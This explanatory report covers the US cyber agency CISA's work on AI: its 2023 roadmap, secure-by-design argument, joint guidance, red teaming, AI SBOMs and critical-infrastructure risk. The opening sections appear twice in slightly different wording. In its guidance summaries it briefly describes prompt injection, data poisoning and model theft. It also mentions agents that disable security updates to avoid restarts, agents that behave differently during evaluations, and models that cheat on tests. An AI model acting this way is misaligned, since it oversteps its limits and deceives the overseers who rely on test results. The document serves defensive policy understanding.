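# CISA and artificial intelligence: the US cyber agency's roadmap, guidance and work on critical infrastructure

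## What is CISA, and why did it take up AI?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of critical infrastructure protect theirs. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would seriously harm the country. US policy sorts them into 16 sectors. In 2023 CISA began to treat artificial intelligence as part of both jobs. AI tools might help its analysts find intruders and software flaws. Federal agencies and infrastructure companies were also adopting AI systems that attackers could tamper with, and attackers had AI tools of their own.

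Congress created the agency in November 2018 by turning an existing DHS directorate, which had done much of the same work, into a body with its own name and director. It can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. In November 2021, for instance, it used one to set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of software flaws that attackers have already used, and to give agencies deadlines to fix them. These directives do not apply to companies, states, or military and intelligence networks.

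Private companies own and run most critical infrastructure, and CISA mostly advises them. It publishes warnings, shares information about threats, and tests the defenses of organizations that ask. It also works with sector risk management agencies, the federal departments responsible for particular sectors, such as the Department of Energy for energy. At a December 2023 hearing, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, praised Congress for creating a "defense-only, non-regulatory agency" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Congress had made one exception in 2022, when it told CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. Those rules were still unfinished at the time of the hearing, and Stamos urged CISA to complete them. None of these powers lets CISA force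 a software company to fix its product or an AI developer to test a model.

### The argument that AI is software

CISA has little power to compel companies, so it has tried to persuade them to change how they build software. In April 2023 it launched Secure by Design, a campaign to make software makers, not their customers, responsible for building security in from the start. CISA asks manufacturers to take responsibility for what happens to their customers, be open about flaws, and put senior management behind both. Products should be safe out of the box, without customers having to change a long list of settings or pay extra for protection. Stamos described a counterexample in his testimony. After hackers broke into Microsoft's systems, several federal agencies struggled to investigate because their basic cloud subscriptions lacked the necessary activity logs.

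In August 2023 Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser at the agency, extended the campaign to AI. They wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is "a type of software system" and that talk of how it works too often "swirls with mysticism", in effect excusing its makers from ordinary discipline.

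## What is CISA, and why did it take up AI?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of critical infrastructure protect theirs. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would seriously harm the country. US policy sorts them into 16 sectors. In 2023 CISA began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as part of both jobs, for three reasons. AI tools might help its analysts find intruders and software flaws, federal agencies and infrastructure companies were adopting AI systems that attackers could tamper with, and attackers could use AI too.

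Congress created CISA in November 2018 by turning an existing DHS directorate, which had done much of the same work, into an agency with its own name and director. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act by issuing binding operational directives, but these do not bind companies or states, or apply to military or intelligence networks. In November 2021, it used a directive to set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of software flaws that attackers have already used, and to give agencies deadlines for fixing them.

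Private companies own and run most critical infrastructure, and CISA mostly advises them. It publishes warnings, shares what it knows about threats, and tests the defenses of organizations that ask. It works with sector risk management agencies, the federal departments responsible for particular sectors, such as the Department of Energy for energy. At a December 2023 hearing, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, praised Congress for creating a "defense-only, non-regulatory agency" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In 2022, however, Congress had told CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, and Stamos urged the agency at the hearing to get that reporting system running. None of these powers lets CISA force a software company to repair its product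 or an AI developer to test a model.

### The argument that AI is software

CISA has little power to compel companies, so it has tried to persuade them to change how they build software. In April 2023 it launched Secure by Design, a campaign to make software makers, not their customers, responsible for building security in from the start. It asks manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security, to be open about flaws, and to put senior management behind both. It also asks that products be safe out of the box, with few settings to change and no extra fee for protection. Stamos described the opposite in his testimony, saying that after hackers broke into Microsoft's systems, several federal agencies struggled to investigate because their basic cloud subscriptions lacked the necessary activity logs.

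In August 2023 two CISA officials, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring, extended the campaign to AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They called AI "a type of software system". It processes data and uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That makes it powerful, but its makers still have to design it, test it, fix its flaws, respond to attacks and eventually retire it. The software industry already has accepted practices for each of these steps.

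Lai and Spring complained that AI engineers had been skipping ordinary software security practices. In their examples, a program that loads a model file should not run any code an attacker has hidden in it, and flaws in AI systems should get public identification numbers, as other software flaws do. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software, should also cover models and their data. They expected the problem to get worse as growing pressure to adopt AI led developers to take more shortcuts and leave the repairs for later, which engineers call technical debt.

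A trained model can fail even when its code has no bugs. Someone can alter an image so that a car's vision system misreads the road or security-camera software overlooks an object. The behavior comes from the training data and the numbers the model learned from it, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Ian Swanson, chief executive of the AI security company Protect AI, told the House Committee on Homeland Security at a hearing in December 2023 that AI is "not just code" because it also includes data and a complicated training process, and that securing those takes different tools.

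Lai and Spring had already conceded part of this. Using the same examples of altered images, they accepted that such attacks differ in practice from the input errors that security teams already know how to handle. But they argued that failures peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who alters an image wants to change the model's output, and can also do that by breaking into the computer that runs the model, using methods that attackers have practiced for years.

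That is good advice on what to fix first, but it is much less help to a developer who has already done the ordinary work and still has a model that strangers can fool. Lai and Spring did work through one such problem. They wrote that because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data. Taken literally, that would stop a company from offering a public chatbot trained on anything it was unwilling to publish, which is a far stricter rule than AI companies follow.

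In October 2023, CISA reissued its Secure by Design principles with agencies of 13 other governments, and they noted that the principles also apply to makers of AI systems and models, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023).

Jen Easterly, CISA's director from 2021 to January 2025, described the stakes as higher than her technical staff did. In *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on November 14, 2023, she said that AI held "immense promise" for cybersecurity but, as "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes", also presented "enormous risks". Her view is in some tension with the staff's position that AI is one more kind of software. If AI is that powerful, the case for treating it like other software depends on the claim that most of the damage will come through familiar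 weaknesses.

### The Roadmap of November 2023

Easterly announced the plan two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave CISA several tasks on AI. CISA (2023) divided its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* into five "lines of effort". The roadmap refers to AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its flaws. It also refers to co-sealed guidance, which is non-binding advice published jointly by several agencies, often from several countries.

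| Line of effort | Aim | Examples of commitments | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Strengthen cyber defense with AI tools, within the law on privacy and civil rights | Compile an inventory of CISA's AI uses; try out AI for finding flaws in government software | More responsible uses of AI tools across the agency |
| 2. Assure AI systems | Help agencies, companies and state and local governments adopt AI that is secure by design | Check that SBOM tools cover AI software; write guidance on red teaming | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
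| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Assess AI threats and recommend defenses | Set up JCDC.AI, a group in which AI companies and CISA share information on threats; publish material on emerging risks | Number of publications and engagements |
| 4. Work with other agencies, allies and the public | Contribute to national AI policy and international good practice | Write and co-seal guidance on AI security with foreign partners | Share of AI guidance and policy documents written with partners |
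| 5. Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit and train staff | Hire interns, fellows and employees with AI skills; teach the legal and ethical side of AI | More AI expertise in the workforce |

Under the second line, CISA also made a smaller commitment to run an AI vulnerability through its coordinated disclosure process as a trial. In that process, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the maker prepares a fix before the public hears of it. The trial bears directly on the dispute about whether AI is ordinary software. The process works well for a badly written file loader, but it may not work for a model that misreads altered images, because the maker may have no fix to prepare.

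The measures are the weak part of the document because most of them count activity. CISA could meet the third line's measure by publishing more papers and holding more meetings about AI threats, without making any power station safer. The second line's measure is closer to what matters, but CISA would need to know whether companies were following its advice, and it had no general power to make them report this. CISA called its measures "notional", acknowledged that measuring effectiveness was challenging, and promised sharper definitions in its annual operating plans.

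The Roadmap covered 2023 and 2024 only. CISA has since archived it, and its copy now carries the word "ARCHIVE" on every page.

### How CISA used AI itself

CISA had used AI for years before it wrote the Roadmap, to analyze threat data, process reports of security flaws and take apart malicious software, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*. Keeping an accurate list of these uses proved harder. A 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the cybersecurity entries in the DHS inventory for 2022.

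The inventory listed two tools, both part of a CISA system that shares information about cyber threats with companies and other governments. One scored how far users could trust each piece of information. The other looked for names and other personal details in the submissions, so that an analyst could remove any unrelated to the threat. In July 2023, well into the audit, CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool was not AI. The DHS office that compiled the inventory had relied on each part of the department to describe its own systems correctly. The office defended the entry by saying that the tool met the order's broad definition of AI, and the tool was still on the public list in November.

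GAO then assessed the remaining tool against 11 practices for managing AI responsibly. CISA had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. It had done nothing on the other two, which concerned the sources and reliability of the tool's data, both basic issues for a system that flags information as private. CISA later documented its data sources and testing procedures and began to track, among other things, the tool's rate of false detections. By January 2025 GAO had closed all eight of its recommendations as implemented. That same month DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 15 uses of AI at CISA.

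Biden's order also required a more ambitious trial, which would test AI for finding and helping fix flaws in government software and networks. CISA ran it from late 2023 to early 2024 and summarized it in a fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. The aim was to learn whether products that use AI detect vulnerabilities better than products that do not. The team chose a task for which accuracy could be defined and tested, within a service that CISA already offered, and focused on newer tools such as those built on large language models. Every product had to be available by the end of 2023. The team tried the tools during real security assessments of federal networks and in a controlled environment.

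The results were lukewarm. AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools, not a replacement. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool, and the improvement might be negligible. Some tools were also unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA's fact sheet does not name the products or give detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI tools and existing tools differed in performance. The findings cover detecting flaws, not fixing them.

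The verdict applies to products from 2023. By July 2026, CISA was running a far stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos, on the source code of federal software and had already found multiple vulnerabilities with it, according to Tarre (2026), *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, which draws on a Reuters story.

Lisa Einstein, who led the 2024 pilot, became CISA's first Chief AI Officer that August. She had been a senior adviser on AI since 2023 and had helped write the Roadmap. Biden's order required many agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, but not CISA. Axios reported that CISA chose to create the post at a time when banks, water systems and power companies were asking it for advice on adopting AI safely. Einstein's job was to build an office to work out how CISA and infrastructure operators could best use AI. The post later became vacant.

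### What Congress heard and proposed

The House subcommittee that oversees CISA held its hearing on December 12, 2023, a month after the Roadmap appeared. Its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and its senior Democrat, Eric Swalwell, accepted the agency's basic argument. Garbarino said that AI is software "at its core" and that CISA should build it into existing programs instead of creating new ones. Swalwell was pleased that the Roadmap had not tried to "reinvent the wheel" and asked colleagues to reject cuts to CISA's budget.

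All four witnesses came from industry, and they wanted different things. Swanson supported Secure by Design but thought CISA should explain in much more detail how to apply it to AI. He asked for a machine learning bill of materials, which would record a model's data, algorithms and training as well as its software components. He argued that nobody can protect systems they have not counted, and he doubted that any company or agency could list all the models it was using. GAO's audit, published two months later, supported his doubt on a small scale, finding that DHS had listed two AI tools for cybersecurity and got one of them wrong.

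Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM mostly wanted CISA to carry out its existing plan. She urged it to train its staff, find out where AI was in use, and send warnings through the information-sharing centers that each industry already runs. Garbarino asked her whether CISA had the expertise to support red teaming of generative AI, one of its new tasks. She answered that CISA was "like everyone else" in looking for people with AI skills. She added that finding a weakness is easier than repairing it, because repairs take data scientists as well as security staff.

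Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, which sells data and industrial technology, warned the House Committee on Homeland Security against duplicating other agencies' work. He said CISA should not write its own framework for assessing AI risk, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had one, or build its own testing environments, because the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had that task. He also said CISA should work through the Energy Department's cybersecurity office on the electric grid. His position on testing conflicted with the Roadmap, in which CISA had committed to creating an AI testbed. O'Neill worried that a small manufacturer that had to satisfy several overlapping sets of requirements might give up on AI altogether.

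Stamos, by then chief trust officer at the security company SentinelOne, talked less about securing AI than about the companies that attackers were already beating. He said criminal groups had reached a level of skill that, four or five years earlier, he had seen only in government hackers, and an ordinary insurance company could not hire the specialists to resist them. He hoped AI would give its existing staff some of the specialists' abilities. He wanted CISA to provide the incident-reporting system and to help get companies to share what they learned during an attack, when their lawyers usually tell them to keep quiet. He also expected attackers to automate their work, until small groups of people on each side were supervising AI agents that broke into networks or defended them.

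Two bills introduced in May 2024 would have written some of this into law. One of them, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have had CISA and NIST adapt the national catalogs of software flaws to cover AI, much as Lai and Spring had recommended. It would also have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents, to which companies could report voluntarily.

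The other bill dealt with CISA's organization. Troy Carter, a Democrat who had questioned the witnesses in December, introduced the CISA Securing AI Task Force Act with Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, according to FedScoop's *House bill calls on CISA to form AI task force*. CISA's director would have had a year to assemble a task force from across the agency. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *CISA Securing AI Task Force Act* (2024), gave the task force ten duties, including coordinating CISA's AI work, finding gaps in its AI workforce and making its inventory of AI uses accurate. The task force would also have had to check whether CISA's existing programs dealt with the "unique safety and security challenges" of AI, a concern close to the objection Swanson had raised. It would have briefed Congress every six months, and the law would have expired after five years.

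Neither bill became law. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

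## What does CISA tell people who build and use AI to do?

CISA's main advice on AI is in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published on November 27, 2023, 13 days after the Roadmap. Another 21 agencies added their seals, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, bringing the total to 23 agencies from 18 countries. Seventeen outside organizations contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies the advice is meant for also helped shape it.

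The agencies wrote mainly for providers, meaning organizations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and release it under their own name. A company that builds a customer service tool on somebody else's model is also a provider. CISA stressed that the advice covers all types of AI systems, not just the most advanced models. The guidance gives providers most of the responsibility for the same reason Secure by Design does, because customers usually cannot see enough of a system, or do not know enough, to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell customers what they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

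### The four stages

At the design stage, a provider should decide whether the task needs AI at all, then work out who might attack the system and what harm could follow. Much of the detailed advice concerns parts from other companies. Because a model file can hide an attacker's code, the agencies advise providers to treat outside models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. They also want providers to restrict what a system can do by itself, such as changing files. This limits the damage from prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. For example, an attacker who hijacks an email assistant can't use it to delete messages if it can only draft replies.

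During development, the main danger is tampering with what goes into the model. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data or user feedback that a model learns from, so that it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The agencies tell providers to hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as other software suppliers, and to have a substitute ready for essential systems. They also tell providers to track each version of their models, data and prompts, so they can restore a clean copy after an attack. Providers should document where the training data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail. A provider that finds bad data will need these records to work out which models learned from it, though the records do not prevent poisoning.

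Once a model is deployed, attackers may try to steal it, either by breaking in and copying its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by sending it enough questions to build an imitation from the answers. Questioning a model can also expose its training data. Access controls help against break-ins, but providers have to monitor queries and block suspicious ones to stop theft by questioning. The agencies also ask providers to publish a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can check that they have the genuine version. Before release, providers should test the system's security, including by red teaming, and tell users about its known limits. As under Secure by Design, they should make the safest settings the default and supply good activity logs at no extra charge.

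The last stage is operation and maintenance. Providers should log the system's inputs, as far as privacy law allows, and watch for changes in its outputs, which may be the first sign of an intruder. Because a small change to the data, the model or its standing instructions can alter the system's behavior elsewhere, the agencies advise providers to treat a major update as a new product version and let customers try it first. Providers should also permit outside researchers to look for flaws, and share what they learn from incidents.

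### Later guidance for users, operators and AI agents

The Guidelines are less useful to an organization that only uses AI or runs a model built by another company. In January 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the joint guidance for AI users, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends ordinary security measures such as multifactor authentication and backups.

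NSA led the next document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024). It is for organizations that run other developers' models on their own computers or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. It advises them to ask the developer for a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how, and to inspect the model in a separate secure area before using it. The weights need the tightest protection because they are the product of all the data and computing power that went into training. NSA and its partners suggest storing the weights in isolation and letting no one access them alone. They also link many of the recommendations to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections that CISA and NIST recommend to every organization. A security team can fit the AI advice into a checklist it may already use.

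NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May 2025 with CISA and other agencies, covers three risks:

- **The data supply chain.** Data that an organization gets from others may be inaccurate, or an attacker may already have tampered with it.
- **Maliciously modified data.** Attackers may poison the data, or craft inputs that a model misclassifies.
- **Data drift.** The data a system meets in use may gradually come to differ from its training data, making it less accurate.

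The agencies' examples show that poisoning training data can be cheap. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses rather than files. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the content. The agencies estimate that an attacker could gain enough control of some datasets to poison them for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the people who compile the list include a hash of each item, anyone who downloads the item later can detect the change. Hashes do not help with items that were already bad when the list was compiled, or with data gathered by automatically crawling the web, which has no trusted original for comparison.

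The agencies' ten general safeguards include recording where data came from, digitally signing each revision, encrypting data and limiting who can access it. For drift, they advise regular monitoring and retraining. They suggest that gradual change is probably drift and abrupt change is probably tampering, but this is only a rule of thumb, since a patient attacker could make changes slowly.

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC led CISA, NSA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK in publishing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Agentic AI systems plan and take actions through software tools with little human direction. The guidance sorts their risks into five categories.

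| Risk | Example | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has wide access to financial systems, and an attacker who takes over one of its tools can approve payments | Give each agent only the access its task needs |
| Design and configuration | A system checks an agent's permissions once, at startup, and keeps relying on the answer | Check permissions at every request |
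| Behavior | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Set explicit limits and test for such shortcuts |
| Structural | One agent produces a false result and other agents accept it | Isolate agents and restrict them to approved tools |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one made the mistake | Keep unified logs that agents cannot alter |

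The agencies advise organizations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to give agents more freedom only as testing justifies it. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. For now, they say, organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is a demanding standard. The agencies note at the start of the same document that agents increasingly support essential functions in critical infrastructure and defense, and an operator that followed the advice strictly would have to withdraw some of those agents.

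In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI center, which tests advanced models, issued voluntary guidance on how companies developing such models can secure their test environments, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

### Red teaming as software testing

CISA's most detailed defense of the idea that AI is software is *AI Red Teaming*, a piece on testing that Jonathan Spring, by then deputy chief AI officer, and Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic adviser, published on November 26, 2024. They argued that red teaming is one part of evaluating AI, which is itself one part of evaluating software. Engineers have more than four decades of experience with testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Broadly, verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks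 that it does the job people need it to do. A company that set up a separate process for AI would spend time and money relearning much of this.

They answered three arguments that AI is different from other software. The first is that AI can endanger people. They replied that ordinary software already has. In the 1980s, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. One flaw was hard to reproduce because it depended on the order in which operations happened to run. The second argument is that AI must cope with unfamiliar situations. They replied that automatic brakes must cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third is that AI is unpredictable. They replied with the example of NGINX, a popular web server, in which researchers found a flaw in 2021 that let an attacker take control by changing as little as one byte of input.

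The first two replies are persuasive, but the third overstates the similarity between AI and other software. Spring and Bawa called all software "fundamentally probabilistic" and cited Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem does not make programs random, and engineers can still prove useful things about particular ones. The NGINX flaw also had a cause in the code that programmers could find and correct. By contrast, when a model gives a dangerous answer in one test out of a thousand, a tester can often only estimate how frequently it will happen again. Spring and Bawa accepted that AI needs different tools and some adaptation, but they did not explain how testers should decide when a failure rate is low enough.

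Outside CISA, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues also treat AI red teaming as a specialized form of cyber red teaming in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, but they emphasize that the older practice must evolve to handle weaknesses unique to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that red teaming should also examine how an organization governs its system and whether the original design made sense, though it still considers red teaming only a small part of what AI security and safety require. CISA's testing framework has room for questions about design, but the agency's own testing services are mostly technical.

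### Who does what: CISA, NIST and the Commerce Department's AI center

CISA shares this work with two bodies at the Commerce Department. One of them, NIST, develops standards and methods for evaluating AI, and CISA advises it on what is practical for people who defend networks. CISA uses NIST's standards in its services and advice.

The Commerce Department's AI center, founded at NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, leads the testing of advanced models before release. In late 2024 it set up a task force, TRAINS, to test them for risks to national security and public safety. CISA was a founding member and contributed its knowledge of cybersecurity testing. CISA has a larger role once an organization is using an AI system, when it can scan the system for known flaws or try to break into it if the organization asks. Spring and Bawa wrote that partners had already begun asking CISA to test large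 language models in this way.

The center, which was renamed CAISI in 2025, also studies whether tests can be trusted. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers red-teaming competitions and how AI models cheat on agent evaluations. Cheating matters for CISA's own advice because ASD's ACSC and its partners warned that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation. An organization that expands an agent's access after good test results may then be relying on behavior that the agent shows only in tests.

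### Listing what an AI system contains

Lai and Spring argued in 2023 that SBOMs should cover models and data, and CISA took up the idea in the Roadmap. In May 2026, after about six months of work, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), with CISA taking part, published an agreed international version, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Because AI systems are also software, the group added its AI elements to the ordinary list of components instead of replacing it. CISA and its partners updated that list in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

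An AI version has to cover models, datasets and outside services as well as code. *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice to water utilities from their information-sharing center, WaterISAC, said a utility might learn from one how a system uses data, which external services it depends on, and which models or datasets may contain sensitive information.

This information is harder to use than a list of software components. When researchers find a flaw in one version of a software library, a security team can search its SBOMs for products that contain it. A dataset's name does not show whether someone has poisoned the data, and there may be no published flaw to match it against. Many developers start from another company's model and never see its training data, so they cannot list what is in it. NSA and its partners advise buyers to ask model developers to certify that their training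 data contained nothing known to be compromised, but buyers must still rely on the developer's word. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cyber agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 document to change as the technology does.

### Open-source AI

CISA has been fairly friendly to openly released models. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* (2024), two of its officials, Cable and Black, compared the debate over these models to arguments about open-source software in the 1990s. They wrote that most of the security community had concluded that publishing security tools, which can help both attackers and defenders, does more good than harm, partly because many attackers would get them anyway. They also thought the websites that distribute models and training data should adopt the protections that software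 repositories were already introducing.

Cable and Black separated two kinds of harm. In the first, the person running the model causes harm deliberately, for example by attacking a network or making sexual images of someone without consent. Safeguards inside an open model are weak protection here because that person can often remove them, so Cable and Black looked to other defenses, such as leaving certain material out of the training data and making the software under attack more secure. In the second, the person running the model wants to avoid harm, as when a power company installs a model with a hidden vulnerability. Developers can do more about this kind because the company has good reason to keep their protections in place.

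Many "open" AI models are harder to inspect than open-source software. Anyone can read the source code of an open program and look for flaws, but these models come with published weights and no training data. Cable and Black accepted that this leaves users with a limited ability to find or fix weaknesses. In a July 2026 guide, CISA recommended that federal agencies treat such models as proprietary software of uncertain origin and apply stricter controls, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). The rule is sensible because an agency that cannot examine how a model was made gets little security benefit from an open license. It also means that many models described as open will not get the favorable treatment that CISA gives to open-source software.

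### Voluntary advice and its limits

This advice is voluntary, and it is hard to tell whether a company has followed it. Under the Guidelines, a provider should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", but the agencies set no pass mark or minimum amount of testing, so a company that tested for an afternoon and one that tested for three months could both claim to have complied. Within weeks of publication, Swanson asked Congress for more detailed instructions. The later documents give more detail about safeguards but rarely specify results.

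Some of this vagueness reflects the state of the science. NSA and its partners wrote that it was impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering bad data out of web-scale training sets, because researchers were still working on them. The agentic guidance likewise said that small changes in wording could alter the result of a security evaluation. But an auditor can easily check whether a provider keeps logs, signs its model files or requires multifactor authentication, and the agencies could have marked such items as a minimum for every provider.

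Most evidence that organizations use the guidance is indirect. WaterISAC forwarded the SBOM document to utilities, and partners asked CISA to test their language models, but neither shows that a developer changed a product. When the Guidelines came out, NCSC's Claire W said in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that NCSC and CISA would review them regularly, and welcomed feedback on how organizations had implemented them. Australia's copy, published by ASD's ACSC (2023), still lists the release date as its last update. The agencies have kept their advice current mainly by publishing new documents.

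The best defense of such general advice is that it gives many governments a common starting point. A developer that sells in Japan, Germany and the United States can work from one set of expectations. The 18 countries would also have found it much harder to agree on detailed tests. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, has similarly argued that common expectations for SBOMs matter more as more countries adopt them.

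The AI SBOM guidance is voluntary, but it could help companies meet parallel duties under the EU's AI Act once those take effect, the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In the United States, contracts are the more immediate way to make such advice binding. NSA, CISA and their partners advise organizations to consider security requirements when they buy AI systems, and to seriously consider demanding formal certification of training data. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small water utility probably has to accept the supplier's terms.

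## How has CISA dealt with AI risk to critical infrastructure and elections?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, could have made some federal AI guidance mandatory for infrastructure companies. Within 90 days, and every year afterward, each sector risk management agency had to send DHS an assessment of how AI might expose its sector to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The agencies had to coordinate with CISA's director on cross-sector risks. Within 180 days, DHS had to publish safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners, drawing on NIST's framework for managing AI risk. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory.

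DHS published the guidelines at the end of April 2024, so the 240 days ran out in late December. President Trump revoked the order about four weeks later, and the guidelines stayed voluntary.

### Three kinds of risk

In Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, Easterly said CISA led the drafting of the guidelines for DHS. The guidelines sort AI risks into three categories. The first is attacks that use AI, such as cloning a plant manager's voice to trick an engineer into giving up a password. The second is attacks on AI systems, such as altering the sensor data that a power company's model reads so that it misses a fault. The third is failure in the design or use of AI, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a model trained on mild winters may underestimate power demand in a severe one, and staff who trust it may not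 notice. Hogan Lovells' *Security snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists overreliance, poor maintenance and statistical bias among the causes of such failures.

CISA was right to include failures that involve no attacker, because a company that treated AI purely as a security problem would miss them. Doing so also took the agency beyond its main expertise in intruders. Judging whether a model forecasts electricity demand well enough, for example, is a job for power engineers.

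The sector agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, according to GAO. They reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and they expected more complex uses later.

### GAO's review of the sector assessments

All the agencies submitted their first assessments as required, 17 in total, with one for each sector and a separate one for elections. GAO compared them with six activities it drew from federal guidance on risk and published the results in December 2024.

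| What GAO looked for | How many of the 17 assessments did it |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk by combining likelihood and impact | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
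| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The main gap was that only one assessment covered how likely the risks were. Without an estimate of likelihood, an agency could report that a corrupted model might cut off a city's power, but it had no basis for saying whether that risk deserved more money than ordinary phishing. GAO did not say which sectors particular findings applied to because the information might be sensitive.

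The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a shortage of data on how their sectors used AI. But most had also followed a CISA template that left out the likelihood of each risk, its overall level and the matching remedy, so GAO's findings partly reflect shortcomings in CISA's own work. CISA officials accepted that the guidance needed improvement, and in August 2024 they issued a new template that filled most of the gaps but still did not fully address likelihood.

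CISA officials reasonably said that there was little history from which to estimate probabilities, and an invented percentage could do more harm than giving no figure. But agencies could still have ranked their risks roughly and given their reasons, which would have been enough to set some priorities.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with every sector risk management agency. The work is mostly a change to a form and its instructions. DHS agreed and set a target of March 31, 2025. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, when GAO gave a new target of March 31, 2027, two years after the original. DHS attributed the delay to a review of infrastructure policy that Trump had ordered in March 2025. The review paused work under National Security Memorandum 22, the 2024 document that sets out how the government protects critical infrastructure.

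### The Board and the division of duties

Biden's order also required DHS to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. In April 2024 Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, appointed 22 members and chaired the Board. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. Easterly was not a member, and the Board advised Mayorkas directly.

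With the Board's advice, DHS published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. The framework gives voluntary duties to five groups:

- Cloud providers should vet their suppliers, control access to their data centers and watch for suspicious activity.
- Model developers should design systems securely, test them for dangerous capabilities and bias, and support independent assessments of the riskier models.
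- Infrastructure owners should keep up their ordinary defenses, be open about how they use AI and tell developers how it performs.
- Civil society, which here includes universities and consumer groups, should contribute research and help develop standards.
- Governments should use AI responsibly in their own services and support good practice through law, regulation and work with other countries.

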